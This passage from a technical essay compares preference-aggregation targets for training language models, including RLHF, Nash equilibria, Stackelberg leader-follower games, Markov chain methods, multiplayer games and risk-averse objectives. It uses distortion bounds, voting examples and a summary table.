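A reward maximiser picks the Borda winner if there is no limit on how far the policy may move. Gölz and colleagues prove that the Borda winner's distortion is at most the square of the equilibrium's, so at most 5.5 when β = 4.6. For large β, it is at least about β, which is twice the equilibrium's distortion.

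The difference is much larger when the policy must stay within a set KL divergence of the reference policy μ. Suppose 95 judges give K a utility of 1, H 0.2 and J 0, while five give J 1 and the others 0. At β = 4.6, J wins 5.9% of its comparisons with K, and H wins 4.8%. If K makes up 98% of the pool, these comparisons largely determine the fitted rewards, and the reward model scores J above H. Now suppose that μ almost never produces K and splits its answers between H and J. The KL limit keeps K rare, so training on the reward model favors J, which has an average utility of 0.05. The equilibrium favors H, which wins 68% of its comparisons with J and has an average utility of 0.19.

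Gölz and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with β. At β = 10 the construction can produce a ratio of 500, compared with the equilibrium's bound of 5, but only if K makes up more than 99.99% of the pool. They also prove that RLHF's distortion has no finite bound if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. For this reason, they are concerned about LMArena's sampling, which favours new and highly ranked models.

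These are worst cases, and they don't show how much utility RLHF loses in practice. Gölz and colleagues leave open what RLHF's distortion is when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself, which is a natural way to collect data. The equilibrium's bound compares it only with policies that satisfy the same KL limit. If every policy near μ is poor, the equilibrium will be poor too, even with a distortion of 1.

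### How much depends on the noise

As β grows, choices reveal less about the strength of preferences, and the bound grows without limit. Suppose judges never make mistakes, and 51 of them prefer E by 0.01 while 49 prefer F by 1. The equilibrium would choose E and get about 1/96 of the best average utility.

The assumption that all judges share the same β also matters. Suppose 40 careful judges (β = 10) prefer E by 0.3 and 60 hurried ones (β = 2) prefer F by 0.3. E then wins 59% of comparisons. The method therefore favors E, even though F has the higher average utility, because it treats the hurried judges' mistakes as indifference.

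Metric voting gives a bound without any noise by assuming that judges and candidates are points in a space, and that candidates closer to a judge are better for that judge. In *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) recount that the equilibrium's expected average distance from the judges is at most three times the lowest possible. They prove that for any single candidate the equilibrium might pick, the average distance is at most about 8.1 times the lowest, which matters to a user who sees only one response. However, random dictatorship also has a bound of 3, so the equilibrium's bound of 3 is no reason to prefer it. The metric assumption also restricts what people can want. As Gölz and colleagues point out, if one person likes both x and y and another likes x, the second person must like y as well.

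### High averages and unequal outcomes

Suppose 80 judges give E a utility of 1 and F 0, and 20 do the opposite. The equilibrium always answers E, which gives the highest possible average utility, 0.8, but leaves 20 judges with 0. A developer who wanted to maximize the worse-off group's utility would give each answer half the time, lowering the average to 0.5. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility necessary but not sufficient, and leave fairness to future work.

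*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) drops the requirement that everyone receives the same mixture. A model that can tell the two groups apart could give E to the 80 and F to the 20, for an average of 1. The paper's algorithm, GLHF, learns one policy that depends on a user's groups, which may overlap. With enough data, it matches Gölz and colleagues' bound in every group at once. The number of comparisons it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population.

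They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring utility with separate ratings. In the worst-off group, the best fixed mixture had 1.08 times the average utility of GLHF and 1.28 times that of the ordinary equilibrium. The test is small, and because the comparisons were simulated, it can't show whether real choices reveal strength of preference. GLHF also requires data on which groups each user belongs to, and its guarantee applies only to the average within each group, so it doesn't protect a person whose tastes differ from the rest of the group.

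### Guarding against an opponent who isn't there

Koriyama and Liang (2026) object in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that a worst-case target is more pessimistic than reward-based training and may not suit generative models. When a deployed model answers a user, nobody is choosing a rival response to defeat it.

The example with 100 judges shows how much utility the cautious approach can lose. If every judge gives their first choice a utility of 1, their second 0.5 and their last 0, always answering C has an average utility of 0.575, while the equilibrium has 0.5. Whatever the utility of the second choice, as long as it is the same for every judge, C remains the best answer and the equilibrium's average utility is 13% to 14% lower than C's.

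The best reply comes from the proof of the distortion bound. The imagined opponents include the policy with the highest average utility, which the developer can't identify from comparisons, and the bound holds because the equilibrium ties with or beats that policy. Suppose that only the 35 judges who rank B first care much, and everyone else's utilities are a tenth as large. The rankings are unchanged, but B's average utility is now 0.36, the equilibrium's is 0.25 and C's is 0.22, so hedging does better than always answering C.

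Caution also has no separate drawback on prompts with a Condorcet winner. The only choice left there is the older one between a majority winner and a compromise.

### A leader and a follower

In Stackelberg learning, Pásztor and colleagues replace the simultaneous game with one in which the players move in turn. A leader gives a response y, and a follower sees it and gives another, y'. The follower tries to win the comparison, and the leader picks the response that does best against the follower's reply. Without a penalty, the leader maximises

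min over y' of P(y over y').

In the example, the follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. The leader does best with C, which has the smallest worst defeat. The leader therefore follows the Simpson–Kramer rule and has the same problems with clones. Pásztor and colleagues value the leader's consistency because some applications need the same answer every time, but it loses to a rival that always answers B.

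They also argue that the follower helps individual users find what they want. If a user rejects each answer, the model can keep applying the follower and produce C, B and A in turn. Of the 100 judges, 40 see their favourite at once, 75 within two answers and all 100 within three. With independent draws from the equilibrium, the expected shares are 34%, 56% and 69%. But any method that never repeats a response also shows all three within three answers, so most of this advantage doesn't depend on the game. When judges prefer E to F by 51 to 49, the follower's best reply to E is E, so the minority never sees F.

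In experiments with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the leader tied with a Nash-MD policy, and the follower's revised answers beat that policy 59.4% of the time. An extra attempt alone doesn't explain the gain, because when the Nash-MD policy revised its own answers, the revisions won only 49.3% of comparisons with the originals, while the trained follower's revisions of the leader's answers won 60.6%. The judge was the preference model used in training, so these figures are limited evidence about what people would prefer.

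With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the follower had a length-controlled win rate of 44.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 35.0% for the leader. On IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable instructions, the follower's accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 71.7% for the leader. Training a model to revise answers is evidently useful, but it can reduce accuracy. Neither result compares the leader's target with the equilibrium.

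### Moving from response to response

Koriyama and Liang's alternative has no opponent. It starts with a response x and moves to a response y with probability proportional to

μ(y) · e^(U(x, y)),

where U(x, y) is larger when people are more likely to prefer y to x. Repeating the step produces a Markov chain, a random process in which each move depends only on the current response. The target is the chain's stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time spent on each response.

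In the example, if the reference policy is uniform and U is the log-odds that a judge prefers y to x, the chain at A moves to C 66% of the time, stays at A 22% of the time and moves to B 12% of the time. In the long run it spends 28% of its time on A, 33% on B and 39% on C. The penalised equilibrium with the same payoffs and reference policy is almost the same, at 27%, 34% and 40%.

Koriyama and Liang prove that the two targets nearly agree whenever preferences are close to a ranking, and that the speed of convergence depends on the cyclic part of the payoffs, not on their overall size. For the 100 judges, the cyclic remainder is 0.708, and each step removes at least 29% of the remaining distance. After two steps from the even mixture, every probability is within one percentage point of its final value. Their theory suggests that two rounds of training could capture most of the benefit when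 cycles are weak.

The targets differ when the pull towards μ is weak. Multiplying U by a large number makes the chain almost always move from A to C, C to B, and B to A. It therefore spends a third of its time on each, and this mixture loses to a rival that always answers C. Using the chain avoids a worst-case objective but loses the guarantee that comes with one.

### More than two players

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that a single opponent can't represent a varied population of judges. In their game, each of n policies is trained to give a response that judges prefer to those of all its rivals, with a penalty for moving away from μ.

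This can change the target considerably. Suppose three unpenalised policies compete, each judge picks a favourite from their three responses, and identical responses share the win. On a question that splits judges 51 to 49, always answering E is no longer an equilibrium. If both rivals answer E, a policy that answers F wins 49% of the judges, while one that also answers E wins a third. The equilibrium policy answers E 53% of the time and F 47%. For the 100 judges, its probabilities for A, B and C are about 0.18, 0.46 and 0.36. As the number of competing policies grows, the probabilities approach the shares of judges who rank each response first, as in random dictatorship.

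However, the training update in the paper replaces this group comparison with the average of a policy's pairwise win rates. When all players use the same policy, that average equals the win rate against any one of them, so the symmetric equilibrium is again the ordinary minimax winner. The practical version uses a weighted mix of earlier policies as opponents. The paper reports consistent gains over two-player methods on instruction-following benchmarks, but those gains could come from more varied opponents in training, so they don't show that a multiplayer equilibrium is a better target.

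### Giving bad outcomes more weight

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* objects to averaging because a policy that usually wins but sometimes loses badly can have the same win rate as one that is always acceptable. It replaces the average with a risk measure from finance, such as the average over the worst half of outcomes. In the paper's main version, the outcomes are a response's win rates against the different responses an opponent might give.

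For the 100 judges, an unpenalised equilibrium that counts only the worst half answers A with probability 0.32, B with 0.48 and C with 0.19. A rival that always answers C wins 53% of comparisons against it. This version doesn't help a minority of judges, and on the 51 to 49 question it still always answers E. Protecting groups requires a separate risk measure over judges, which the paper also defines.

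The paper proves that the game still has a symmetric equilibrium, so one model can train against itself. In its experiments, win rates showed no statistically significant drop, and safety results improved across several opponents and on categories of harm held out from training. If other researchers replicate these results, the case for relying on average win rates alone becomes weaker, at least where rare failures do serious harm.

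The table compares the targets on the 100 judges. The last column again assumes a utility of 1 for a judge's first choice, 0.5 for the second and 0 for the last. Different utilities could reverse the order of the targets in that column.

| Target | A, B, C (rounded) | Strongest rival's win rate | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax winner | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Stackelberg leader | 0, 0, 1 | 60% | 0.58 |
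| Markov chain, even reference | 0.28, 0.33, 0.39 | 54% | 0.51 |
| Three players, group comparison | 0.18, 0.46, 0.36 | 51% | 0.51 |
| Worst half of outcomes | 0.32, 0.48, 0.19 | 53% | 0.49 |

### Disputes about values and disputes about facts

Data can't settle whether 51% of judges should decide an answer for everyone, or whether small gains for many people outweigh a large loss for a few. Even the distortion results depend on a value judgement, because averaging utilities assumes that one person's benefit can be measured on the same scale as another's. Someone who rejects that assumption may accept majority rule as a fair procedure, and the voting axioms that the equilibrium satisfies don't refer to utility.

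Researchers could test whether people choose more randomly when they care less by asking the same people to repeat comparisons and to say, separately, how much each one matters to them. This would also show whether β differs between groups. If strongly and weakly held preferences were equally consistent, the main welfare argument for the equilibrium would fail.

Experiments could also measure the loss from pessimism by training a reward-based policy and an equilibrium policy on the same comparisons, then asking new users to rate each response on its own. The average rating would test the distortion argument, and the ratings within each group would show which users bear any loss. A fair test of the follower would give every method the same number of attempts and let users stop when satisfied.
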